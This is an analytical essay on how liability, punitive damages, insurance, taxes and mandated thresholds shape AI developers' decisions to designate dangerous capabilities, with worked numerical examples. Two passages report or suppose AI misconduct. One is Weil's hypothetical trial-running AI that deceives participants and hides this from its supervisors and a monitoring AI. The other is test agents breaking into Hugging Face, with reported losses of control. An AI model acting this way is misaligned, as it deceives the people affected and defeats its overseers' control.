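The most obvious limit on liability is that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company has too little reason to be careful or buy insurance, and too much reason to take up dangerous work. A developer's market value also overstates what its victims could collect, because much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster would destroy. Trout adds that companies may count on a government bailout.

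Victims also have to win in court. Suppose the developer in the running example can lose at most $200 billion in the catastrophe. Of that, $20 billion would come from lost business and reputation even if nobody sued, and the other $180 billion depends on the courts.

| Chance that victims win | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 0% | 33% |

After an epidemic, victims might struggle to show that anyone had used an AI model at all. Negligence law also requires them to show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so if the safeguards would have prevented exactly half of such catastrophes, victims would lose every time, and the developer would pay nothing for a decision that added $50 billion of expected harm. If the safeguards would have prevented 60% of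 catastrophes, victims could win every time.

A criminal's decision to use the model for an attack can also break the chain of causation between the developer and the victim's harm, especially if the developer couldn't have foreseen the attack. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. The criminals would have little money, so what the developer pays would depend largely on how the state divides damages among defendants. Suppose a jury assigns 5% of the blame to the developer. In some states, victims can still collect the whole award from any one defendant, and the cutoff stays at 4.8%. In others, the developer owes only its 5% share, or $49 billion, and the cutoff rises to about 13%.

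Other harms are too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a company that publishes details of its training methods. Slower competitors catch up, the leading companies feel pressure to hurry, and one of them causes an accident. No court would hold the company that published the details responsible for the accident.

Victims abroad may win a judgment in their own courts but be unable to collect it if the developer has few assets in their country. This weakens the developer's incentive only if domestic claims don't already exhaust its assets. If 25% of the $1 trillion loss falls on the developer's own country, domestic claims alone would exhaust its $200 billion. If only 4% does, as in an epidemic that strikes everywhere equally, the developer would face $40 billion of claims and its cutoff would be about 14%. Weil suggests treaties under which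 countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Liability would also matter less if a state took over the leading companies, because it has little influence on governments, which often have legal immunity.

Finally, some disasters would leave no working courts, or nobody to sue. For those, the threat of ordinary damages adds nothing to *b*.

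Despite these serious limits, even weak liability can help substantially. If models' probabilities were spread evenly, a 10% chance of paying would remove about 64% of the extra loss caused by the developer's 33% cutoff. The reduction is this large because the developer's worst mistakes are failures to designate models just below 33%, and liability leads it to designate those models first.

### Punitive damages for near misses

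Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of disasters that no company could pay for. When a smaller accident reveals that risk, courts would award *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who sue. The calculation has four steps.

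1. The jury sets ordinary compensation at $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.
2. It estimates the chance, when the company released the system, of a catastrophe too large to compensate. Weil uses 0.2%, with an average loss of $1 trillion.
3. It multiplies the two to get an expected loss of $2 billion.
4. It divides this among the victims, who each receive another $20 million.

The company pays $2.01 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage, and other companies learn what such a risk costs.

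The award has to be larger if a dangerous system might not cause a small accident first. In the running example, the developer needs another $24 billion of expected liability to bring its cutoff down from 33% to 2%. If a missed capability has a 20% chance of causing a near miss that ends in court, the award has to be $120 billion. If the chance is 10%, the award has to be $240 billion, which is more than the developer can pay. So the scheme can run into the same insolvency problem it was designed to avoid.

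#### Constitutional limits

American courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. Weil argues that this requirement is poorly suited to deterring harm, and that state courts or legislatures could drop it.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a state legislature can't override it. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200. If the limit were nine times the compensation, a $120 billion award would require a "near miss" that had done over $13 billion of damage. In 2007 the court also barred juries from using punitive awards to punish a company for harming people outside the case, a group that includes nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. A 1993 decision gives Weil some support. The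 court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages in a dispute over oil and gas rights, and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done.

#### Guesswork by juries

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries to improvise their estimates and the results to vary wildly. He doubts that such erratic estimates would make companies more careful, since companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

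The size of the award depends on probabilities that nobody can check. In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk adds $1 billion to the award and the second adds $80 billion. A jury that put the chance of extinction at one in ten million would award $9 billion instead of $81 billion.

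Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, even if nobody states them, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also thinks random errors matter little as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. That is true only if companies can pay the awards in full. If the award is $480 billion a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, the average is still $120 billion, but a developer with $200 billion would pay an average of only $50 billion. With a 20% chance of a near miss, its cutoff would be 4.3% instead of 2%.

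#### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer could also reduce its liability by preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits, without making a catastrophe any less likely. If it found a way to stop 90% of near misses, its cutoff would rise from 2% to about 13%, and the public would lose most of its early warnings.

Weil would therefore make the award depend on how far the measures that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. A company whose AI system deceived its supervisors would face a heavy penalty, because fixing the deception would also make much worse outcomes less likely. The company might face no penalty for an error in a medical chatbot's advice. Trout doubts that courts could find reliable links of this kind. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are rare, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them leave the larger danger in place, but he sees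 no strong reason to expect either.

The scheme might apply to the Hugging Face break-in, but it would be hard to use. The intruding agents reached five customer datasets, so ordinary damages would be small. A jury would have to decide how likely it was, when OpenAI began the test, that hundreds of agents with the same abilities would do something far worse.

### Should lawsuits come first?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in a 2024 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than broken contracts) should have an important but secondary role. In Weil's account, they see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They think tort law can't deal adequately with very large harms and that its rules change too slowly to keep up with AI. A leader who underestimates the danger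 may press ahead regardless of liability. They also worry that strict liability could hold back innovation.

Weil replies to the second point that a legislature can announce the rules before any accident happens. Companies respond to the damages they expect, so the rules can change their behaviour without waiting years for the first verdict. To deal with reckless leaders, he proposes compulsory insurance. On innovation, he argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer collects all the benefits, but in the running example other people bear half the loss from an over-designation.

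They also disagree about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which van der Merwe and colleagues suggest as a possible model. It requires American nuclear operators to insure themselves up to a limit and caps their liability there. This guarantees victims some money but removes the incentive to prevent damage above the cap. If a similar law capped damages at $20 billion, the cutoff in the running example would be 20%. Weil thinks that the bargain can work for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe.

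Much of the disagreement depends on which disasters one expects. Lawsuits could bring a large developer close to the social cutoff if the disaster is a traceable accident that costs tens of billions of dollars. But for an epidemic that kills millions, van der Merwe and colleagues have the better case, unless courts accept Weil's punitive damages. Neither side thinks one tool is enough. The case for taxes and mandated thresholds depends partly on how well lawsuits would work.

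### What insurance could add

Insurance can make a developer less careful because somebody else pays for the accident, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose the developer that could lose $200 billion buys full cover for its damages, and the premium is the same whether or not it designates the model. Its cutoff rises from 4.8% back to 33%. If the insurer charges the full expected cost of clearing a risky model, the cutoff stays at 4.8%. Insurance lowers the cutoff further only if it also raises the total that victims can collect. If they could collect $500 billion and premiums were accurate, the cutoff would be 2%.

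No insurer offers close to that much. Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion, and cover of that size would lower the developer's cutoff only from 4.8% to about 4.5%. He proposes that courts start with a low estimate of the insurable amount and raise it for any company that buys more cover.

Insurers have several ways to counter moral hazard. They can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, leave it to pay the first part of any loss, or refuse cover until it improves. Some also fund safety research or enforce private safety codes. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk and to hide information. In a later article, Trout examines when the good effects outweigh the bad. (He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.) He finds that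 insurers have little room to improve safety where an accident would hurt the product's buyers, because the market already disciplines the seller. They have more room where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders, because companies can't pay for all the damage and their founders tend to be overconfident.

Trout concludes that frontier AI fits this second description, but that the right kind of insurance won't appear without government intervention. He proposes a narrow mandate for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual* (an insurer owned by its customers), would cover the few major developers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to monitor the others. The mandate would bar developers from using a *captive*, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the company would still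 bear the risk.

Insurance premiums have an advantage over damages because the developer pays them before a disaster. A company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe, or thinks one is impossible, still has to pay this year's premium.

An insurance mandate could easily raise the cutoff, though, depending on its details. Weil suggests requiring more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the developer's own designation triggered this requirement and added $1 billion to its premiums, its cutoff would rise from 4.8% to about 14%. The requirement should therefore depend on the results of outside tests, which the developer can't change by declining to designate a capability as dangerous.

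#### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurers can't cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt them too. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes that the government insure developers against such losses. Every developer above a certain scale would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected cost of the disasters that the model might cause. American nuclear operators pay for a similar guarantee, but the government set their fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so operators paid the same fee for a safer plant of the same size.

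The government would price the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, every year. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each person gives an answer, predicts what others will answer, and earns more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Under certain conditions, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee. It would spend some of the money from fees on safety research, with larger grants for projects that more developers had chosen to fund.

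The fee works even for the risk of extinction, because the government collects it in advance. But Trout recommends basing it on the computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. A fee based only on this would be the same whether or not the developer designated the model dangerous, so it would not change the cutoff. It would discourage large training runs, much as the nuclear fee discouraged large plants. To affect designation, the survey would have to cover each company's safeguards, and the fee would have to fall when they improved.

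### How the law stands

Recent state laws on frontier AI do little to raise *b*. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, also requires yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026)). California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but in the running example the cutoff would stay at 33% even if the developer were sure to be fined $1 million. The frameworks and audits could matter more as evidence in other lawsuits.

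Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, by 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property, but victims must generally show that the product was defective.

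Proposals in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, restrict state AI laws, or do both. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft by Massachusetts representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A week earlier, senators from both parties had called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft from June would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

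Overriding state law could greatly affect liability, because most American tort law is state law. Judges sometimes decide that federal rules displace injury suits even when Congress didn't say so. Weil wants any federal AI law to include a clause that rules this out.

#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its dangerous testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity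 failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count many more violations when a company has misled many people. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the same law and a related one. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, although it may be hard to determine how much profit came from a test.

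None of this would make OpenAI pay for the catastrophes it risked. The demand for a court order to change its practices is probably more important, since a judge can order a company to remove a danger before it causes a disaster. Such an order would affect decisions directly instead of through *b*.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Such harms are easier to trace than an epidemic, so these cases are likely to make developers more careful about chatbots' conversations than about weapons.

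### Can a designation be used against the developer?

To win a negligence case, victims usually have to show that the developer could have foreseen the danger. For punitive damages, they usually have to show that the developer knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. A developer's formal statement that its model has a dangerous capability is excellent evidence that it could foresee the danger and knew about it.

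California is already using OpenAI's own warnings against it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", and adds that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A public designation, like the one OpenAI made for Astra, would be more specific than a general warning.

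This could cancel out the benefit of liability. Suppose victims of the catastrophe have a 10% chance of winning a lawsuit if the developer cleared the model, and a higher chance if it designated the model dangerous and added safeguards. As before, the safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The cutoff then changes as follows.

| Chance that victims win after a designation | Developer's cutoff |
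|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 50% | Never designates |

At 20%, the developer's cutoff is the same as it would be with no liability. At 50%, the developer would rather leave a model it knows to be dangerous without safeguards than put that knowledge on record.

The effect reverses if courts treat designation as a sign of care. If victims have a 50% chance of winning against a developer that cleared the model, and 10% against one that designated it, the cutoff is 5.2%. This is plausible when the test results survive, because a company that declines to designate may have to hand over its tests and emails, and a jury that reads them could conclude that it ignored the danger. California also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so keeping quiet has legal risks. A developer's safest course might be to avoid running the test, unless courts also penalise companies for what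 they should have known.

A developer may face more legal risk from writing down its reasoning than from the designation itself. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave people eligible for jury service descriptions of car companies that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish a company more if it had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives at stake, and using a higher value per life didn't reduce the punishment. A developer that published its cutoff, its estimate of *H* and its reasons for clearing a model at 1.5% would give a future jury similar evidence.

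Strict liability would remove part of the problem, since victims could get compensation without proving what the company knew. Weil's proposal to drop the recklessness requirement would do the same for punitive damages. More narrowly, a legislature could stop victims from using a developer's designation of a capability as dangerous to prove negligence. American federal courts already apply such a rule to repairs made after an accident, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but it doesn't cover a designation made before the accident. The new rule should protect only the designation and still let victims use the test results as evidence. Otherwise developers could use it to hide what they had found.

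## When is a mandated threshold or a tax better than liability?

A developer pays damages only after a disaster, and only if it has the money and someone can prove the case. A government can act before a disaster by charging the developer for releasing a model without a designation, or by ordering the designation. A charge and an order require different information from the government and fail in different ways.

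### A charge on undesignated release

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could tax activities whose costs fall on other people, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the ideal tax rate equals the extra cost the activity imposes on others. They don't discuss designating capabilities as dangerous, but the standard method also applies there.

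Suppose a developer that releases a model without designating it pays *p* × *t*, where *p* is the probability that the capability is present and *t* is a rate set by the government. The developer then designates when

*p* × (*bH* + *t*) > (1 − *p*) × *aL*,

and its cutoff equals the social one when

*t* = (*a* − *b*) × *H*.

In the running example, that is 48% of $50 billion, or $24 billion. At a 10% probability, releasing the model without a designation would cost the developer $2.4 billion in tax and save it $350 million, so it designates the model. At 1%, the tax is $240 million and the saving is $485 million, so the developer pays the tax and releases the model without a designation, which is the right decision for everyone combined.

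The rate is lower than the $49 billion of harm that falls on outsiders, because an over-designation hurts outsiders too. Charging *p* × $49 billion would lower the cutoff to 1%, as full damages would.

To set the rate, the government has to know *H* and both of the developer's shares. It doesn't need to know *L*, since the developer knows what a designation would cost it. The loss share depends on the developer's profit margins and its competitors' plans, which are trade secrets, and *H* is as hard to estimate here as anywhere else. An error in the rate has fairly mild consequences, though. The cutoff is 3.7% if the rate is half what it should be, and 1.0% if it is twice what it should be.

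The larger problem is *p*. The tax bill depends on it, and the developer runs most of the tests.

| Share of the true probability that the developer reports | Tax on a model at 10% | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $2.4 billion | 2.0% |
| Half | $1.2 billion | 3.7% |
| A tenth | $240 million | 13% |
| None | $0 | 33% |

A company can understate *p* without lying. It can choose weak tests, start from a low prior or give its testers less time. The government would therefore need its own testers, or outside testers that the company doesn't control.

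A regulator could also wait and charge the developer $24 billion only if the capability turns out to have been present. The developer would then act on its private estimate without having to report it. Unlike damages, this charge doesn't depend on an accident, because testers can discover a capability before anyone misuses it. But if later tests find only half of the capable models, the charge has to be $48 billion, and tests may never settle whether a model like Claude Opus 4 had the capability.

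A flat fee doesn't depend on *p*. If every undesignated release cost $471 million, the developer's cutoff would again be 2%. But the government would have to set the fee almost exactly right. At $400 million the cutoff is 6.7%, and at $500 million the developer designates everything, including models that are certainly harmless. The fee is also the same for a model with a 0.01% risk as for one with a 1.9% risk, so it would discourage many safe products.

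### Measurement, incidence and leakage

Faivre and Cen consider taxes on many of AI's side effects, from higher electricity bills to lost jobs, and catastrophic risk is among the hardest to tax. They describe the capability, its probability and the expected harm as "inherently speculative". In such cases, governments often tax a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to accompany the harm. Computing power is the obvious proxy for dangerous capabilities, but a developer would owe the same tax whether or not it designated the model, so the tax wouldn't move the cutoff. Companies would also restructure their models to stay just under any size limit. Lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks would give developers a reason to designate or add safeguards, but Faivre and Cen warn that a company might pass the benchmark while barely reducing the risk.

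One proposal for the dangers of very large models is a tax on unusually high profits. This is much easier to collect, but it doesn't correct the developer's decision about when to declare a capability dangerous. If the developer's losses from an over-designation and from a missed capability are both lost profits, a 40% profits tax reduces each by 40%, so its cutoff stays at 33%. The revenue could still pay for testing. The US government's 2026 budget gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, up to $10 million. One release taxed at a probability of 1% would bring in 24 times that amount.

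*Incidence* refers to who bears a tax after prices adjust. A developer might recover part of the charge from customers by raising its prices. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices can be part of how a corrective tax works, because people use less of the harmful product. That reasoning makes more sense for electricity than for a capability that one criminal needs to use only once. If the developer recovered half of the charge, its cutoff would be 3.7% instead of 2%.

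*Leakage* means that the activity moves to where the tax doesn't apply. A tax on sales to a country's customers is harder to escape than a tax on training models there. But Faivre and Cen also argue that the government should tax the activity at its source when the harm is hard to reverse, for example when a model without safeguards is available without restriction. These recommendations conflict for frontier AI, because a sales tax doesn't apply to a model that the developer uses only internally, and companies can avoid a tax on development by moving.

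Some people object that a company may treat a tax as a fee for permission to do harm. In the example, the tax is partly meant to work that way, since a model at 1% ought to go ahead. The objection is stronger when no payment could make up for the harm, or when the company has reasons to pay that society doesn't share. If the head of a company believes that a designation would make the company lose a lead over its competitors worth another $10 billion, its cutoff is still about 30% with the $24 billion rate. An enforced order to designate at 2% would bind this company like any other.

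One practical argument for a tax in the United States is that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Ordering the designation

A law can fix the capability threshold, the cutoff or both. To choose a cutoff of 2%, the government only needs to know the cost ratio. The developer's shares no longer matter, because the developer no longer makes the choice. Somebody still has to check *p* to enforce the law.

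Just above the 2% cutoff, the developer in the running example saves about $470 million by breaking the rule, and it saves less at higher probabilities. If audits catch half of violations, the fine must exceed $940 million to deter this. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million, which is nearly enough. California's fines under SB 53 are far too small to deter the developer. A power to stop the release would work better than either law's fines.

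An auditor could honestly estimate a 3% probability where the developer estimates 1.5%, so the law would have to specify whose estimate counts. The law could require the developer to show that the probability is below the cutoff, but ordinary benchmarks can rarely show that.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants usually hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. An auditor of AI systems has even more room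 to please a client, because nobody can check a probability by taking another reading.

### Rules that make developers publish, and rules that fix the line

Most laws on frontier AI require a developer to have thresholds and leave it to choose them.

| | Who sets the capability threshold? | Does it fix a cutoff? | What backs it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
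| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | No | Fines |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer, subject to review by the European Commission | No | Fines, and limits on sale in the EU |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Government, in secret | Not publicly | Nothing, since developers take part voluntarily |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | Reputation |
| November 2026 proposal | Government | Not stated | Federal examiners |

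SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they must report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, since acting too early could lock in bad rules. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence, but a developer with a 33% cutoff could keep it and still comply fully.

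The amended RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed this ban. The ban would have come much closer to a mandated cutoff, because a court judging what is "unreasonable" has to weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it.

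The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter divide each risk into tiers, explain which tiers they consider acceptable, and promise not to proceed if the risk is too high. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on that chapter. In METR's earlier version, the developer decides which risks are unacceptable, using its tests, its threat analysis, and the scale and probability of harm. So the developer still sets the cutoff, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, fine the company, and restrict or recall a model. A company that chose a cutoff to suit itself would risk losing access to the European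 market. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover both the EU Code and SB 53.

The US federal government makes its own designation under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order sets up a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to selected partners. Keeping the standard secret makes it hard to game but also prevents outsiders from judging whether it is a good one. The article recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government make the final decision.

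#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by the end of January 2027.

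The accord doesn't set a capability threshold. Its main addition is auditors who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also promised to work to stop their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Such an audit might have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But it could miss a model that helps people design pathogens, because answering biology questions very well may be just what its designers intended.

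#### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would have government agencies set the capability threshold instead of developers. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, following the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities. In high-risk military and intelligence work, companies that knowingly hid serious risks could also be liable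 for the harm.

A common scale would stop companies from redefining a threshold when a model gets close to it, and fixed safeguards would stop them from choosing lighter protections to make a designation cheaper. But the proposal doesn't specify how sure the examiners must be that a model belongs at a given level. In the running example, they would correct the developer's decision if they acted at a 2% probability. The mandate would change nothing if they waited until a capability was more likely than not, because the developer's own cutoff is already stricter, at 33%.

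Senators have discussed a less specific standard. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft that Stan reported would let the government block unsafe models. This would apply something like a negligence test before any harm occurs. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

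### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. His work on companies that can't pay their debts also applies to AI developers.

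*Knowledge* usually favours liability, because a company knows its own product and can use that knowledge to decide how careful to be. In AI, the developer knows more about *p*, since it built the model and ran the tests, but governments may know more about *H*, because they have intelligence on who is trying to build weapons and how well hospitals or power grids would cope. Shavell's test also fits AI poorly because it compares what the company and the regulator know, when a developer may not know whether its model has the capability. Liability can give it a reason not to find out.

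A developer's limited ability to pay and its chance of escaping suit are both reasons to prefer regulation to liability for catastrophic risks. If the developer can lose at most $200 billion in the running example's $1 trillion catastrophe, the extra 5% risk from a missed capability costs it only $10 billion in expectation. Its cutoff is then 4.8% even if victims always win, and 21% if they win a tenth of the time. Neither problem would be serious for a traceable accident that cost $5 billion.

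*Administrative cost* counts less against regulation here than it normally does, because only about a dozen companies have frontier safety frameworks. Regulation is usually expensive to administer because a regulator has to check everybody, while courts deal only with the few cases where somebody gets hurt. If examining a model costs $20 million, examining 100 of them costs $2 billion, which is less than the $4.1 billion saved by correcting the decision on just one model at 10%.

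Together, the conditions favour regulation for epidemics and attacks on infrastructure, and liability for harms such as bad medical advice, where the victim knows which chatbot gave it and the company can afford to pay.

### Prices against quantities

Once a government has decided to regulate, it has to choose between a tax and a fixed limit. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman analysed this choice for a regulator who doesn't know exactly what it costs companies to reduce pollution. Under a tax, companies with low costs reduce it a lot and those with high costs reduce it a little, so the regulator can't be sure how much pollution will remain. A limit makes the amount certain but can force companies to spend far more than the reduction is worth. Weitzman found that the tax is better when the harm from each extra unit of pollution is roughly constant, and the limit is better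 when that harm rises more steeply than the cost of cutting each extra unit.

Designation illustrates the advantage of a tax. Suppose an over-designation would cost society $2 billion for one model and $200 million for another, and the regulator knows only that the typical cost is $1 billion.

| Cost of an over-designation | Best cutoff | Cutoff under the $24 billion rate | Cutoff under a uniform mandate |
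|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| $2 billion | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

The tax leads both developers to the right cutoff, because each uses what it knows about its own costs. This assumes that *a* is 50% for both and that the developers' costs are real losses to society. Under the tax, the company that wants to protect a $10 billion lead can also count that figure as a cost, even if losing the lead wouldn't be a loss to society.

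Whether harm rises steeply depends on the threat. If each model poses a separate danger, five unprotected models are about five times as dangerous as one, and a tax works well. If criminals can switch to whichever model lacks safeguards, a tax that persuaded only four of five developers to add them would achieve very little, so ordering all five to comply is better.

Weitzman's test fits this second case poorly, however. In his model, harm accelerates as pollution grows, whereas here the first unprotected AI model does most of the harm and the rest add little. His regulator can also adjust total pollution by small amounts. A designation is either made or not, so a regulator can adjust the quantity only across many models, and only a few frontier models appear each year. A tax is still better when the regulator is mainly uncertain about what safeguards cost, and a mandate is better when one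 failure could undo everyone else's precautions.

### When harm is uncertain and can't be undone

Shavell and Weitzman wrote about risks that somebody could roughly estimate. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) deals with a new technology whose dangers society discovers only over time. Industries that adopt it grow faster, but it may turn out to be harmful, and some of them then can't switch back to the old technology. The planner in the model adopts it slowly at first and faster later, because a disaster seems less likely the longer none occurs.

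If a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, then, surprisingly, the faster the technology improves, the more slowly it should spread. Faster growth raises the benefits, but it also raises the amount that society could lose before it learns whether the technology is dangerous.

They also find that one rule for every industry helps but generally isn't enough, because possible damage differs between industries. A single tax rate for every dangerous capability would have the same problem. If *H* were $5 billion for one capability and $500 billion for another, and the developer's shares stayed the same, the right tax rates would be *p* × $2.4 billion and *p* × $240 billion.

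In 2024, Gans challenged Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns by waiting. If people learn about harms mainly by using the technology, delaying adoption also delays that learning, so faster adoption can be better, especially when it is easy to reverse. Both views can be right for different AI models, because a company can learn from limited use of a model it hosts itself and then withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that anyone can download.

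Whether a release can be undone matters most for a temporary hold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that holding a model back for a month costs society $50 million and allows time for a test that catches 90% of capable models and never raises a false alarm. If nobody can undo the release, the hold is worthwhile when the probability that the model is capable exceeds about 0.1%. If the developer could withdraw the model after that month, and the harm would otherwise occur evenly over a year, the probability must exceed about 1.3%. A regulator could therefore reasonably require a short hold for downloadable weights at a probability far too low to justify a full designation.

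### Combining the instruments

The next table compares the main options in the running example.

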